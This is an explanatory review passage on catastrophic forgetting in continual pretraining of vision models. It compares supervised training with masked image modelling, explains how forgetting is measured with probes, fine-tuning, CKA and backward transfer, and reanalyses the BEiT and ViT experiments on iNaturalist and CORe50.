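# Catastrophic forgetting in continual pretraining of vision models: supervised learning compared with masked image modelling

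## Pretraining in stages, and the two training objectives

Catastrophic forgetting is the tendency of a neural network to lose what it learned from earlier data, quickly and sometimes completely, when it trains on new data. Most vision models begin with pretraining, a long first round of training on a large collection of images. This builds general features that people later adapt to particular uses. In continual pretraining, the same network trains further on each new collection of images as it arrives, and at every stage it may lose features that were useful for earlier images.

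How much the network forgets seems to depend on what it is trained to predict. In supervised pretraining, it predicts labels that people have given the images. In masked image modelling (MIM), it predicts the hidden part of each image from the visible part, without labels. Results differ on how much more one method forgets than the other, partly because researchers use the same name for tests of different things.

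### Catastrophic forgetting

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in 1989, using a small network that learned sums. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reports their figures. The network first learned the 17 "ones" facts, from 1+1 to 9+1 and from 1+2 to 1+9, until it got them all right. It then trained on the 17 "twos" facts alone. Within five learning trials on the twos, its score on the ones had dropped from 100% to 20%. The score was 1% after ten trials and zero by the fifteenth. People also forget old material when they learn something that competes with it, but they forget gradually, so McCloskey and Cohen called the network's forgetting "catastrophic".

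This happens because such a network keeps everything it has learned in one shared set of weights, the adjustable numbers that turn its input into its output. French describes training as movement through a space of possible weight settings. Training on the first set of facts moves the network to a setting that works for those facts. Training on a second set then moves it to a setting that works for the new facts, and nothing in the new data keeps it near one that still works for the old. Researchers had expected some damage. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues guessed in 1986 that the many small weight changes would mostly cancel out in their effect on older tasks (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024, *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*), but the experiments of 1989 and 1990 showed that they do not.

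Van de Ven and colleagues point out that the same network can learn both tasks if the examples are interleaved, so the forgetting is not due to a lack of capacity. Some setting of the weights serves both tasks, but training on one task after the other fails to find it. For this reason, researchers often compare a sequentially trained model with a jointly trained one, which learns from all the datasets together.

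Even in the early work, "forgotten" could mean either that a network failed on its old items or that it also could not relearn them quickly. Hetherington and Seidenberg found that a network which failed on its old items could often relearn them very fast, so some of the old learning had survived in the weights. French notes that later studies found exceptions. The same ambiguity arises with pretrained vision models, where researchers sometimes evaluate the features unchanged and sometimes retrain the network before scoring it.

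### Continual pretraining

The practical motive for pretraining in stages is cost. Companies that want a network to reflect new data tend to retrain it from scratch on everything, according to van de Ven and colleagues, because training on the new data alone damages what the network has already learned. Labelling the new data is a second cost. *Lifelong Representations* (Masip, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues, 2026), a survey of continual learning without labels, gives the example of a delivery robot that moves to a region whose roads and objects its training images barely covered. The robot collects unlabelled images all day, with nobody there to annotate them. The survey also describes this kind of training as almost entirely unexplored at the scale of the largest general-purpose models, so most of what researchers know about it comes from much smaller ones.

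Most research on forgetting has used a different test. Typically, the experimenter splits a dataset of the ten handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each, trains one network on the tasks in order, and then tests it on all of them without further training. The experimenter may or may not indicate to the network which task each image belongs to. In every version, the same model has to learn features and use them to classify images, and it has to be able to perform every earlier task at any time.

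In *Continual Pre-Training Mitigates Forgetting in Language and Vision*, Cossu, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2022) apply continual pretraining to a model that has already been pretrained. At each stage, the model trains only on a new dataset, without access to the earlier ones. To evaluate it, they copy the model, replace the copy's output head with a randomly initialised one, and train the copy on a labelled task. The original continues to the next stage without being trained on that task. This test measures how well the model's features support a new round of training. It would not detect even a complete failure of the old output head on its old classes.

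In their experiments with RoBERTa, a language model, apparent forgetting differed greatly between the two protocols. For the usual test, they trained it to sort scientific abstracts into ten subject categories, two at a time over five stages. Its final accuracy over all ten was about 20%, which is what a model would score if it got only the last pair right, against 80% with joint training. In the continual pretraining version, the model spent five stages predicting hidden words in the same kind of abstracts and then trained on an unrelated task, recognising the emotion in tweets. It scored 92.9% on that task, against 93.4% before the five stages. The two results come from different tasks and the second includes retraining, so the gap between them cannot be attributed to word prediction alone.

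### The vision transformer

MAE, SimMIM and BEiT, the three MIM methods that matter most here, all train some form of vision transformer. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) adapted this design from language processing with as few changes as possible.

1. The network cuts the image into square patches. A colour image of 224×224 pixels gives a 14×14 grid of 196 patches, each 16×16 pixels.
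2. It flattens each patch into a list of numbers and multiplies the list by a learned matrix, which yields one vector per patch. It adds a second learned vector that marks the patch's position, since otherwise the order of the patches would be lost.
3. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention comes first: every patch's vector takes in a weighted mixture of the vectors of all the patches, with weights that depend on their content. A small network then transforms each vector separately.
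4. The last layer puts out one vector per patch. For a description of the whole image, the network either averages these or reads off an extra vector that travelled through the layers alongside them.

Everything up to this point is the encoder, and its output vectors are the features. Layers are called early if they are near the image and late if they are near the output. A head on top of the encoder turns the features into the output required by the training objective. After pretraining, people usually discard the head and keep the encoder. The common "Base" size has 12 layers, vectors of 768 numbers and 86 million weights.

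Very little about images is built into this design. Dosovitskiy and colleagues note that, apart from the division of images into patches, the network has to learn all spatial relations from the data. Much of what a pretrained encoder can do therefore depends on weights that later training can change.

### One step of supervised pretraining

Take a photograph of a cat from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 labelled classes. The encoder turns it into a feature vector. The head, in its simplest form a single matrix with one column per class, turns that vector into 1,000 scores, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The loss, called cross-entropy, looks only at the probability of the correct class:

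loss = −log *p*(correct class | image)

The loss is 0.69 if the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gives 0.01. Training then changes every weight in the head and the encoder slightly, in the direction that lowers the loss, and moves on to the next batch of images.

### One step of masked image modelling

MIM starts from the same photograph and ignores the label. The program picks a share of the patches and hides them. The encoder processes what remains, the head predicts the hidden content, and the loss compares that prediction with the original, counting the hidden patches only. When the target is pixels, the loss is an average over the hidden ones:

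loss = average over hidden pixels of |predicted value − true value|

or the same with the difference squared. The weight update afterwards works exactly as in supervised training.

The three methods fill in this outline differently.

| | MAE | SimMIM | BEiT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Described by | He, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* | Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *SimMIM* | Bao, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *BEiT* |
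| Share hidden | 75%, single patches at random | 60%, random squares of 32×32 pixels | about 40%, in rectangular blocks |
| Input to the encoder | visible patches only | visible patches, plus a placeholder for each hidden one | visible patches, plus a placeholder for each hidden one |
| Head | a small transformer of 8 layers (the decoder) | one linear layer | one linear layer with softmax |
| Target | pixel values | pixel values | one of 8,192 codes per patch |
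| Loss | squared error | absolute error | cross-entropy |

MAE hides a high share of patches because neighbouring image patches resemble each other, so a network can fill a small gap by extending the colours and lines around it, and learns little by doing so. Hiding 147 of 196 patches (75%) mostly prevents this. He and colleagues tested the features with a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on top of an encoder whose weights stay fixed. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 73.5% at a masking ratio of 75%, compared with 54.6% at the worst ratio tested. SimMIM achieves a similar effect by hiding larger squares, whose centres are far from any visible pixel. With squares of 32×32 pixels, Xie and colleagues found that hiding anywhere from 10% to 70% of the image worked about equally well.

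The size of the prediction head affects what the encoder learns. When He and colleagues cut MAE's decoder from eight layers to one, linear probe accuracy fell from 73.5% to 65.5%, while accuracy after fine-tuning the whole network barely changed (84.9% to 84.8%). They argue that the last layers of such a network specialise in reconstructing pixels, and that a deep decoder does this work in place of the encoder. On this reasoning, the late layers of a SimMIM or BEiT encoder, which are followed by only one linear layer, should be more specialised for reconstruction than MAE's. Two MIM models could therefore have different probe scores before any forgetting has taken place.

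A separate network, trained beforehand, assigns each patch one of 8,192 codes, and BEiT learns to predict the codes of the hidden patches. *Teaching Matters* (2022), a comparison of training methods for vision transformers, notes that BEiT has no separate decoder. Bao and colleagues chose codes because they thought pixel targets waste the network's capacity on fine texture and short-range detail, and codes did clearly better in their own tests. In MAE, however, pixel values rescaled within each patch matched codes after fine-tuning (85.4% against 85.3%) and beat them on the linear probe (73.9% against 71.6%).

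BEiT also shows that the form of the loss does not distinguish the two objectives, since it trains with cross-entropy, as a supervised model does. Its "classes" are codes for small patches, computed from the image itself and unrelated to any name a person would give the object in the picture.

### What passes from one stage to the next

In *Continual Learners are Incremental Model Generalizers*, Yoon, Hwang and Cao (2023) write the objective of training in stages as the sum of the losses on each dataset so far, L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₜ. At stage *t*, training can lower only the last term, because the earlier images are no longer available. This is true whether the network learns to predict labels or masked patches. Neither loss has a term that protects features learned earlier, so both kinds of model can forget. The two losses differ in what else changes when the dataset changes.

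A supervised model's classification task usually changes from one stage to the next. Yoon and colleagues split ImageNet into ten groups of 100 classes and train on nine of them in order. A classification head trained on the first 100 classes has no outputs for the next 100. The experimenter can attach a new head, but then the encoder's first gradients in that stage come through a classifier with random weights. Alternatively, the experimenter can add outputs to the old head. If all the classes then share one softmax, the old classes are never the correct label during the new stage, so every update pushes their scores down.

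A MIM head does not have this problem. MAE's decoder outputs the 768 pixel values of a 16×16 colour patch at every stage, whether the images show dogs or satellite views. BEiT also avoids the problem as long as its codes keep their meaning, which Cossu and colleagues ensured by keeping the network that assigns them fixed throughout. If they had also trained that network further, the codes could have shifted from stage to stage, giving BEiT a problem similar to the supervised model's changing classes.

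The MIM task stays the same between stages, but the weights that solve it can change. Fur and rooftops have different statistics, so a model that moves from one to the other will still change the weights of its encoder and decoder. Supervised pretraining can also keep the same task. A model that learns to name 100 kinds of object from photographs and then the same 100 from drawings keeps the same classification head. Van de Ven and colleagues call this domain-incremental learning, where the problem stays the same and only the inputs shift. MIM is always in roughly that situation, while supervised pretraining is only sometimes. An experiment that introduces new classes at each stage therefore changes the images for both models, but changes the task only for the supervised one.

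### Contrastive learning

Contrastive learning, a third kind of training that often appears in this literature, is easy to confuse with MIM because it also needs no labels. It takes two altered versions of one photograph, such as two crops with shifted colours, and trains the encoder to give them similar features. Many versions also push the features of different photographs apart. Masip and colleagues call only those versions contrastive and the rest non-contrastive, but usage is loose, and Yoon and colleagues classify SimSiam as contrastive although it does not push features apart. The network does not reconstruct anything in either variant. It learns which changes to an image to ignore, so the choice of alterations matters a great deal, whereas He and colleagues found that MAE works with cropping alone.

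The difference matters because much of the evidence that "self-supervised" models resist forgetting comes from contrastive methods, and may not hold for MIM. Hu and colleagues (2021), whom Cossu and colleagues cite as earlier support for their own finding, used the contrastive method MoCo-v2. Yoon and colleagues describe the work of Madaan and colleagues and of Fini and colleagues on continual learning without labels as contrastive too. When Yoon and colleagues trained supervised, contrastive and masked models on the same sequence and examined how far across the image each layer's attention reached, the contrastive model changed much like the supervised one, while the masked model behaved quite differently from both.

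## How forgetting is measured in a pretrained model

McCloskey and Cohen measured forgetting by retesting their network on the addition problems it had learned earlier. An encoder without its head outputs only features, so researchers have to attach something that turns those features into answers before they can score it. The result depends heavily on what they attach.

### Four ways to score an encoder on old data

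Each of these tests compares two versions of the encoder, from before and after the later training, by scoring both on test images from the earlier dataset. The tests differ in how much new learning they allow.

To measure old-head accuracy, the researcher puts the classification head from the earlier stage on the later encoder, without retraining it, and counts the correct answers. This is the accuracy that someone still using the old classifier would get. However, the head applies each of its weights to a fixed position in the feature vector. Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022) point out in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* that shuffling the features would therefore look like total forgetting on this test, although every feature would still be there. The test also has no counterpart in masked image modelling (MIM), because although MAE's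 old decoder can reconstruct old images, its pixel error is not comparable with a supervised model's accuracy.

To measure nearest-neighbour accuracy, the researcher computes and stores features for the labelled training images of the old dataset. Each test image then gets the most common label among its closest stored neighbours, often 20 of them. This requires no further training and almost no tuning. However, every feature counts towards the distance, so the many features that record lighting or background can outweigh the few that identify the class. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues repeated their main experiments with this test in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting* (2023) and found the same trends as with linear probes, at lower accuracies.

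A linear probe can detect a little more of the remaining information than the old classifier can, because the researcher fits a new classifier on the old dataset's training labels. Shuffling the features doesn't reduce the probe's accuracy, since the new classifier can adapt to any order. However, the probe misses information that no weighted sum of features can express. Suppose an image shows a cat whenever two features have the same sign, and a dog whenever their signs differ. The features then determine the class, but a linear probe could do no better than guess.

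Fine-tuning allows the most learning, because all the weights train on the old dataset's labels before the test. This can recover information stored in almost any form, but with enough labels the network can also relearn what it had lost, so a high score may reflect either retention or relearning. Training on fewer labels limits how much it can relearn. Yoon and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights in their tests, and Hess, Verwimp and colleagues list their work as an exception among studies that mostly used linear probes.

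### CKA

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two sets of features directly, without labels or a classifier. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it as a way to compare layers and networks. To apply it to forgetting, researchers pass the same images through the encoder before and after the later training. They put the features in two tables, X and Y, with one row per image and one column per feature, and subtract each column's average. The linear version, in the form that appears in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), is

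CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. (Davari and colleagues print the formula with the two norms in the denominator squared as well. That must be a slip, since identical features would then not score 1.)

CKA compares two lists of similarities that cover every pair of images. One list gives each pair's similarity in the old features, and the other gives it in the new ones. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes CKA as the cosine of the angle between these lists. CKA is 1 if the two patterns of similarity match and 0 if they have nothing in common. It doesn't change if the features are shuffled, rotated or all multiplied by the same number.

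Stretching a single feature can change CKA a lot. If an encoder has 100 uncorrelated features of equal variance, and later training makes one of them ten times larger without changing the rest, CKA falls to 0.20. No information is lost, and a linear probe could compensate by dividing one weight by ten. If later training instead deletes one of the 100 features, CKA is still 0.995, even if that feature was the only one that distinguished cats from dogs. CKA therefore measures how much the features have changed, with most of the weight on the largest ones, and this can differ greatly from how much useful information the encoder has lost.

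Some of this sensitivity is deliberate. Kornblith and colleagues showed that a measure unaffected by all invertible linear changes cannot give meaningful similarities when there are more features than images. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the usual CKA estimate is also too high when there are few images, and that an unbiased version corrects this, so that a value near zero means no more agreement than chance would produce.

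CKA also doesn't distinguish changes that improve features from changes that degrade them. In one early block of a network that Davari and colleagues tested, CKA was 0.93 after the second task, indicating a slight change in the features, yet probe accuracy on the first task had risen by 1.26 points.

### Backward transfer, with a worked example

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, proposed a way to condense such scores into one number. After each of T training stages, the researcher tests the model on all T datasets. R(i, j) is the accuracy on dataset j after stage i. Backward transfer is then

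BWT = [ (R(T,1) − R(1,1)) + (R(T,2) − R(2,2)) + … + (R(T,T−1) − R(T−1,T−1)) ] / (T − 1)

Each term in the formula is the final accuracy on a dataset minus the accuracy immediately after training on it. The formula omits the last dataset because no training follows it. Negative values mean forgetting. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used the trained model's accuracy, but the formula works equally well with probe or fine-tuning scores.

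Suppose an encoder trains on datasets A, B and C in turn. Each cell in this invented table shows linear probe accuracy, then accuracy after fine-tuning, both in per cent.

| | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| After training on A | 70 / 85 | 62 / 84 | 55 / 82 |
| After training on B | 65 / 85 | 72 / 86 | 60 / 84 |
| After training on C | 60 / 85 | 64 / 86 | 74 / 87 |

With the linear probe, BWT = [(60 − 70) + (64 − 72)] / 2 = −9 points. With fine-tuning, BWT = [(85 − 85) + (86 − 86)] / 2 = 0. Two researchers using the same encoder and images could therefore correctly report different results, clear forgetting with the linear probe and none with fine-tuning.

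Backward transfer (BWT) also depends on how long each stage lasts. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato trained a plain network on 20 sets of handwritten digits, each rotated by a different angle. BWT was −0.08 (a loss of 8 percentage points) when the network saw each set once and −0.40 when it went through each set five times. A BWT near zero can therefore mean that the model learned little at each stage and had little to forget. An encoder that never updates its weights has a BWT of exactly zero.

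### What a fall in accuracy can mean

A model's score can fall because the encoder has lost information. Images that used to produce different features now produce the same ones, so no classifier trained on those features can separate them. The score can also fall when the information remains but the old head no longer classifies the features correctly. In that case, training a new linear head restores the accuracy. The information may also survive in a form that no linear head can use, so the encoder itself has to be trained again before the information is useful.

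Comparing the old head with a new probe shows how much of a drop is due to a mismatched head. It is harder to distinguish missing information from information that needs retraining, because the network could relearn the material from the labels used in fine-tuning. The fine-tuning scores in the invented table would look the same if the encoder had lost a good deal about A and relearned it during the test. A possible control is to fine-tune a second encoder, with no previous training on A, in the same way. If it also reaches 85%, the first encoder's score is not evidence that it retained anything about A.

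Davari and colleagues argued for retrained probes in 2022. In one experiment, they split CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, into two tasks of five classes each and trained a ResNet, a common type of convolutional network, on one after the other. Accuracy on the first task with the old head fell from about 85% to 63.64%. A new probe on the last block's features scored 80.10%, compared with 85.82% before the second task. Retraining the head therefore recovered roughly 16 of the 22 lost points, and the features themselves accounted for a loss of only 5.72 points. Earlier researchers had measured a CKA of 0.22 for the same block, which on its own would suggest that the first task's features had mostly been lost.

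The choice of test also affected the conclusion about wider networks. On a sequence of ten tasks from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, a ResNet's old-head accuracy on the first task fell from 82.2% to 20.8%, while a new probe still reached 64.8%. Making the network four times wider raised the probe accuracy to 70.5% but barely changed the old-head accuracy (21.2%), so width would seem to do nothing against forgetting if only the old head were tested.

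### "Lost or Hidden?"

A probe gives one accuracy for a whole task. In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) examined smaller pieces of what a network had learned. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses each feature vector using a larger set of units, only a few of which are active for any one image. These units often respond to something recognisable, such as penguins or brown furry objects. Filus and colleagues call them concepts, but stress that they are only stand-ins for human concepts.

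The networks were ResNet-18 models that learned by supervised classification. The experiment had five steps:

1. Train the network on a task and record its features for that task's images.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on those features and then keep it fixed. A unit counts as active if it exceeds its own average on at least 5% of the training images.
3. Train the network on the next task, pass the old images through it again, and feed the new features to the old autoencoder.
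4. Fit a linear translation from the new features back to the old ones, and feed the translated features to the autoencoder as well.
5. For the units that have gone inactive, train linear classifiers to predict from the new, untranslated features on which images each unit used to respond.

This gives five possible outcomes for a unit. The last three divide up the units that at first seem deleted.

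| Outcome | Finding after the later task |
|---|---|
| Retained | The unit is still active in the new features |
| Seemingly deleted | The unit was active before and is now inactive |
| Recovered | It becomes active again after the linear translation |
| Decodable | It stays inactive, but a classifier can still predict it to some degree |
| Lost | Neither the translation nor the classifier brings it back |

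On CIFAR-10 split into two tasks, plain sequential training reduced old-head accuracy on the first task from 93.30% to 66.94%. With Learning without Forgetting, which trains the network to keep reproducing its earlier outputs, accuracy fell only from 91.36% to 90.82%. Many units went inactive under plain training, but the linear translation reactivated a large share of them, and Filus and colleagues found no lost units. A more flexible, non-linear translation did no better overall, and where it helped, it recovered one to three extra units.

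The absence of lost units is weaker evidence than it seems, because a unit counted as lost only if its classifier had an F1 score of exactly zero. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found, so it is zero only if the classifier never makes a correct detection. Even guessing would usually score above zero. The scores of individual units are more informative, and they show that information about two units survived with some damage. One, which responded to birds, became inactive under plain training and stayed inactive after translation, yet a classifier could predict it with a balanced accuracy of 0.88, where guessing gives 0.5. The other, a less coherent unit, reached 0.75.

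Filus and colleagues also found signs of real loss. Except with Learning without Forgetting, the translation restored most but not all of the probe accuracy on the first task. Over ten tasks of plain training, the share it restored shrank slightly as more tasks followed. So in these supervised networks, much of the information that looked forgotten was hidden, and some had become harder to read or had partly gone. They did not test a MIM model. A masked encoder's features might drift less linearly, and a linear translation would then recover less even if the same information survived.

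### Forgetting mixed with later gains

The studies so far suggest that forgetting is much milder in the features than in the performance of old heads. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues dispute this, arguing that backward transfer is a net figure because later stages also teach the network things that help with earlier data. In the invented table, probe accuracy on A falls by 10 points. Training on B and C could have caused that fall by destroying 10 points' worth of features, or by destroying 18 points' worth and adding 8 through new features that also suit A.

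They call the growth of generally useful features knowledge accumulation, and they measure it on a task that the network never trains on. The loss of features for an earlier task is feature forgetting. To relate this loss to what the network learned in the first place, they define relative forgetting of dataset j after n further stages:

rF = (R(j,j) − R(j+n,j)) / (R(j,j) − R(j−1,j))

The denominator of relative forgetting is the accuracy that training on dataset j added. In the invented table, the encoder's probe score on dataset B is 62% after training on A and rises to 72% after training on B. It later falls to 64%, a loss of 8 of the 10 points that stage B added, so relative forgetting is 80%. For A, the comparison is with an untrained encoder. If that encoder scores 30%, training on A added 40 points, and losing 10 of them gives a relative forgetting of 25%.

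Hess, Verwimp and colleagues found this pattern in real networks. They trained ResNet-18 models on 19 tasks of five classes each from MiniImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The features forgot less than the output in absolute terms, but both lost nearly all of what each task had added, except on the first few tasks.

To find out why the model seemed to retain the first tasks, they trained a second model on the same sequence with one task left out, and compared the two models' probe accuracy on that task. Across the first nine tasks, the model that had trained on the task led by 12 to 23 points immediately afterwards, but by only 0.1 to 2.3 points at the end of the sequence. Almost everything it still seemed to retain about the task could therefore also be learned from the other tasks. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that a model's features retain most of what it learns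 in sequential training, although it does not contradict the accuracies that Davari and colleagues measured. A high probe score on old data shows that the features are useful for that data, but does not show which tasks they were learned from.

Scores on new data can also hide the harm that forgetting does to general features. Over the 19 tasks, probe accuracy on the task that the model never trained on rose by 24.9 points. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues then saved a copy of the network after every task and trained one probe on the combined features of all the copies. This combination cannot forget, and its accuracy rose by 36.5 points. It gives the probe many more features, but it kept a clear lead after the researchers reduced them to the original number.

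When objectives are compared, one that produces general features learnable from almost any set of photographs will keep its score on old data, because the model relearns those features in later stages. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues observed something like this with Barlow Twins, a self-supervised method related to contrastive learning. Its accuracy on some early tasks eventually exceeded its accuracy right after training on them, yet for the tasks they checked, leaving the task out of training made almost no difference by the end. Such a model can have positive backward transfer while retaining hardly anything specific to the old data. Masked image modelling may well behave the same way, since edges, textures and shapes recur in most photographs, but they did not test it.

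Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting Is Everywhere*, object that accuracy-based measures mix forgetting with improvements on old tasks that come from later training. They propose a definition that needs no old test data. They let a model generate predictions and then, in effect, train on them. These predictions contain nothing new to the model, so if its behaviour changes on average, it must have lost something. They prove that exact Bayesian updating passes this test even though its parameters change with each observation, so a change in weights is not in itself forgetting. But the definition covers only what affects the model's predictions, which for an MAE would be pixels, so it misses information that remains in the encoder but no longer affects them. Measuring how useful the encoder's features are still requires a probe or fine-tuning.

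The other distinction is between forgetting and falling short of joint training. A sequentially trained model that scores 10 points below a jointly trained one has not necessarily forgotten 10 points' worth. In *Forgetting, Plasticity, and Co-Observation*, Hess, Jha and colleagues (2026) split datasets at random into four parts, so the kind of image did not change between stages. They again combined saved copies of the network so that nothing was forgotten. These combinations still did worse than a network trained at each stage on all the data so far. This held for supervised learning, for Barlow Twins and for I-JEPA, a relative of MIM that predicts the features of hidden regions instead of their pixels. They conclude that some useful features emerge only when a network sees the data together. Networks can also become worse at learning after long training, which adds to the gap.

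### Why linear probes understate masked models

Linear probes suit supervised encoders better than masked ones. The head in supervised pretraining is usually a linear classifier, so training pushes the encoder towards features that a weighted sum can sort into classes, which is almost exactly what a probe tests. The MIM loss rewards features that help to predict hidden patches, whether or not they separate classes linearly. A masked encoder may therefore hold class information in combinations of features that a linear probe cannot use. If its last layers have specialised in reconstruction, as He and colleagues suggest, the class may also be easier to read from earlier layers. Fine-tuning can change how the encoder represents this information, whereas a probe uses the final features unchanged.

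Kaiming He and colleagues trained MAE encoders with shallow and deep decoders. The encoders' accuracy differed by 8 points on the probe but hardly at all after fine-tuning. A researcher with only the probe results would have concluded that one encoder's features contained much less information about the images.

Probe bias can make forgetting in masked models look larger or smaller than it is, because forgetting is measured as the difference between two scores. If training on new images makes the last layers specialise further in reconstructing those images, probe accuracy on the old data can fall even though the encoder still holds the information. But a masked encoder whose classes were hardly linearly separable to begin with has little probe accuracy to lose, and may seem stable for that reason alone. A 5-point drop from 40% is therefore a different result from a 5-point drop from 80%,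 particularly if an untrained encoder already scores 30%.

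## Continuing to train released models: the iNaturalist experiment

The low probe scores of masked models complicate the vision experiments of Cossu and colleagues. They took three publicly available pretrained models and trained each one further on five successive parts of iNaturalist, a collection of labelled photographs of plant and animal species. After each part, they tested how well the model could still learn to recognise household objects. Two of the models were supervised: ResNet101, a convolutional network, and a vision transformer (ViT). The third, BEiT, has the same number of layers as ViT but was pretrained with MIM. The supervised models lost far more accuracy than BEiT, and Cossu and colleagues concluded that the training objective affects forgetting more than anything else they varied.

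They chose the models to change one factor at a time. ResNet101 and ViT have the same training objective but different architectures. BEiT shares most of ViT's architecture but has a different objective. During the five stages, the supervised models kept predicting labels and BEiT kept predicting codes for hidden patches. None of the models used replay or any other technique against forgetting.

The 2024 journal version contains the same vision figures as the 2022 version. Its main addition is a way to shorten pretraining by keeping only the examples whose loss is closest to the median, which Cossu and colleagues tried only on language models.

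### Why the test uses a separate dataset

Someone who downloads a released model often doesn't have the images it was first trained on. Cossu and colleagues therefore measure forgetting on a stand-in, which they call a forgetting control dataset and which should resemble the original training data more than the later data. For vision they chose CORe50, a set of video frames of 50 household objects. As in their language experiments, they fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the control dataset before the first stage and after each of the five stages.

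Earlier vision studies tested their models on the same datasets that made up the training sequence. Cossu and colleagues object that this makes the result depend on which domains the sequence contains. Hess and colleagues raised another problem: later stages teach a model the same features again, which hides what it lost. Testing on a separate dataset helps with this too, because photographs of plants and animals probably reteach fewer of the features that distinguish household objects.

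However, a fall in this score shows how much the model has lost of the ImageNet knowledge that is useful for CORe50. It is not backward transfer in the strict sense, because none of the models trained on CORe50 during pretraining. The test would also miss any change in how well the model recognises the many animals in ImageNet.

### Accuracy after fine-tuning

The table gives accuracy on CORe50, in per cent, after full fine-tuning and after a single epoch (one pass through the training images).

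| | Before | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101, full | 94.72 | 89.88 | 81.29 | 80.82 | 77.78 | 74.35 | −20.37 |
| ViT, full | 90.56 | 90.29 | 81.36 | 81.47 | 79.71 | 77.42 | −13.14 |
| BEiT, full | 90.15 | 88.37 | 86.45 | 86.73 | 87.07 | 86.46 | −3.69 |
| ResNet101, one epoch | 94.28 | 88.40 | 69.93 | 70.43 | 65.91 | 57.60 | −36.68 |
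| ViT, one epoch | 90.56 | 88.48 | 79.33 | 78.60 | 75.01 | 75.72 | −14.84 |
| BEiT, one epoch | 82.51 | 80.55 | 78.06 | 78.88 | 77.27 | 77.06 | −5.45 |

ViT and BEiT started within half a point of each other after full fine-tuning, and BEiT finished nine points ahead. This is the experiment's best evidence that the training objective affects forgetting, because the two models had almost the same accuracy to lose.

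BEiT lost its 3.7 points in the first two stages and then stayed level, while ResNet101 lost another seven points over the last three stages and ViT another four. Cossu and colleagues report no particular relation between forgetting and the length of the sequence. That fits BEiT, but ResNet101 got worse at every stage.

They also write that one epoch of fine-tuning is enough to recover BEiT's original performance, which seems too generous. One epoch brought BEiT to 77.06% after the five stages, compared with 82.51% before them and 90.15% for full fine-tuning. ViT reached 75.72% after the five stages and one epoch, almost the same accuracy as BEiT.

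Longer fine-tuning can hide forgetting. ResNet101's accuracy after the last stage was 57.60% with one epoch of fine-tuning and 74.35% with more. Cossu and colleagues do not report how well a randomly initialised network does after fine-tuning on CORe50, so it is unclear how much of that 17-point gain is relearning. They did run such a control for language. A randomly initialised RoBERTa reached 80.48% at sorting scientific abstracts by subject, against 82.25% for a RoBERTa pretrained on Wikipedia. With that many labelled examples, fine-tuning made up for almost all of the missing pretraining. If the same is true of CORe50, the fine-tuning scores understate forgetting in all three models.

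### The linear probe and BEiT's low starting point

On the linear probe, which rules out relearning in the encoder, the difference between the objectives looks enormous.

| | Before | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101 | 82.50 | 61.99 | 31.02 | 34.71 | 26.41 | 22.01 | −60.49 |
| ViT | 91.90 | 79.38 | 55.20 | 57.98 | 60.49 | 48.25 | −43.65 |
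| BEiT | 52.75 | 52.34 | 51.71 | 51.31 | 53.12 | 52.51 | −0.24 |

BEiT started with a probe accuracy of only 52.75%, about where ViT ended up after losing nearly half of its own, so BEiT's apparent immunity to forgetting in the last column doesn't mean its features were better. ViT's features scored higher on this test after each of the first four stages, and BEiT led only after the fifth, by four points. For someone who wants to use the features without further training, ViT was the better choice for most of the sequence, despite its forgetting.

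BEiT may have kept its score because its 52% comes mostly from broad features such as colour and texture, which training on any set of photographs would maintain. ViT would have had those too, along with features that separate objects by class, which BEiT would have lacked in linearly readable form. Training on iNaturalist would then have damaged ViT's class features, leaving it with roughly the same broad features as BEiT.

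BEiT's low starting score doesn't rule out a fall, though. ResNet101 dropped to 22%, so much lower scores are possible on this test, at least for a convolutional network. To judge BEiT's stability, we would also need the probe accuracy of an untrained vision transformer on CORe50, which is missing. If that were 45%, BEiT would have had only about eight points to lose, and keeping them would mean little. At 10%, BEiT would have kept more than 40 points of accuracy from its learned features through five stages of training, which would be a real sign of stability.

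It is also odd that ViT's starting accuracy was higher with a probe (91.90%) than after fine-tuning (90.56%), since fine-tuning can change every weight that probing can, and others too. Cossu and colleagues tried only a few learning rates and batch sizes for fine-tuning, so they may not have found good settings for this model. They also report each score without a measure of spread, which makes differences of a point or two hard to interpret.

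### Twelve layers and twenty-four

Cossu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the "Large" versions of both transformers, which are wider and have 24 layers instead of 12. Each cell shows accuracy before the first stage and after the fifth.

| | 12 layers | 24 layers |
|---|---|---|
| ViT, full fine-tuning | 90.56 → 77.42 | 92.95 → 87.72 |
| BEiT, full fine-tuning | 90.15 → 86.46 | 90.41 → 90.09 |
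| ViT, one epoch | 90.56 → 75.72 | 90.77 → 87.70 |
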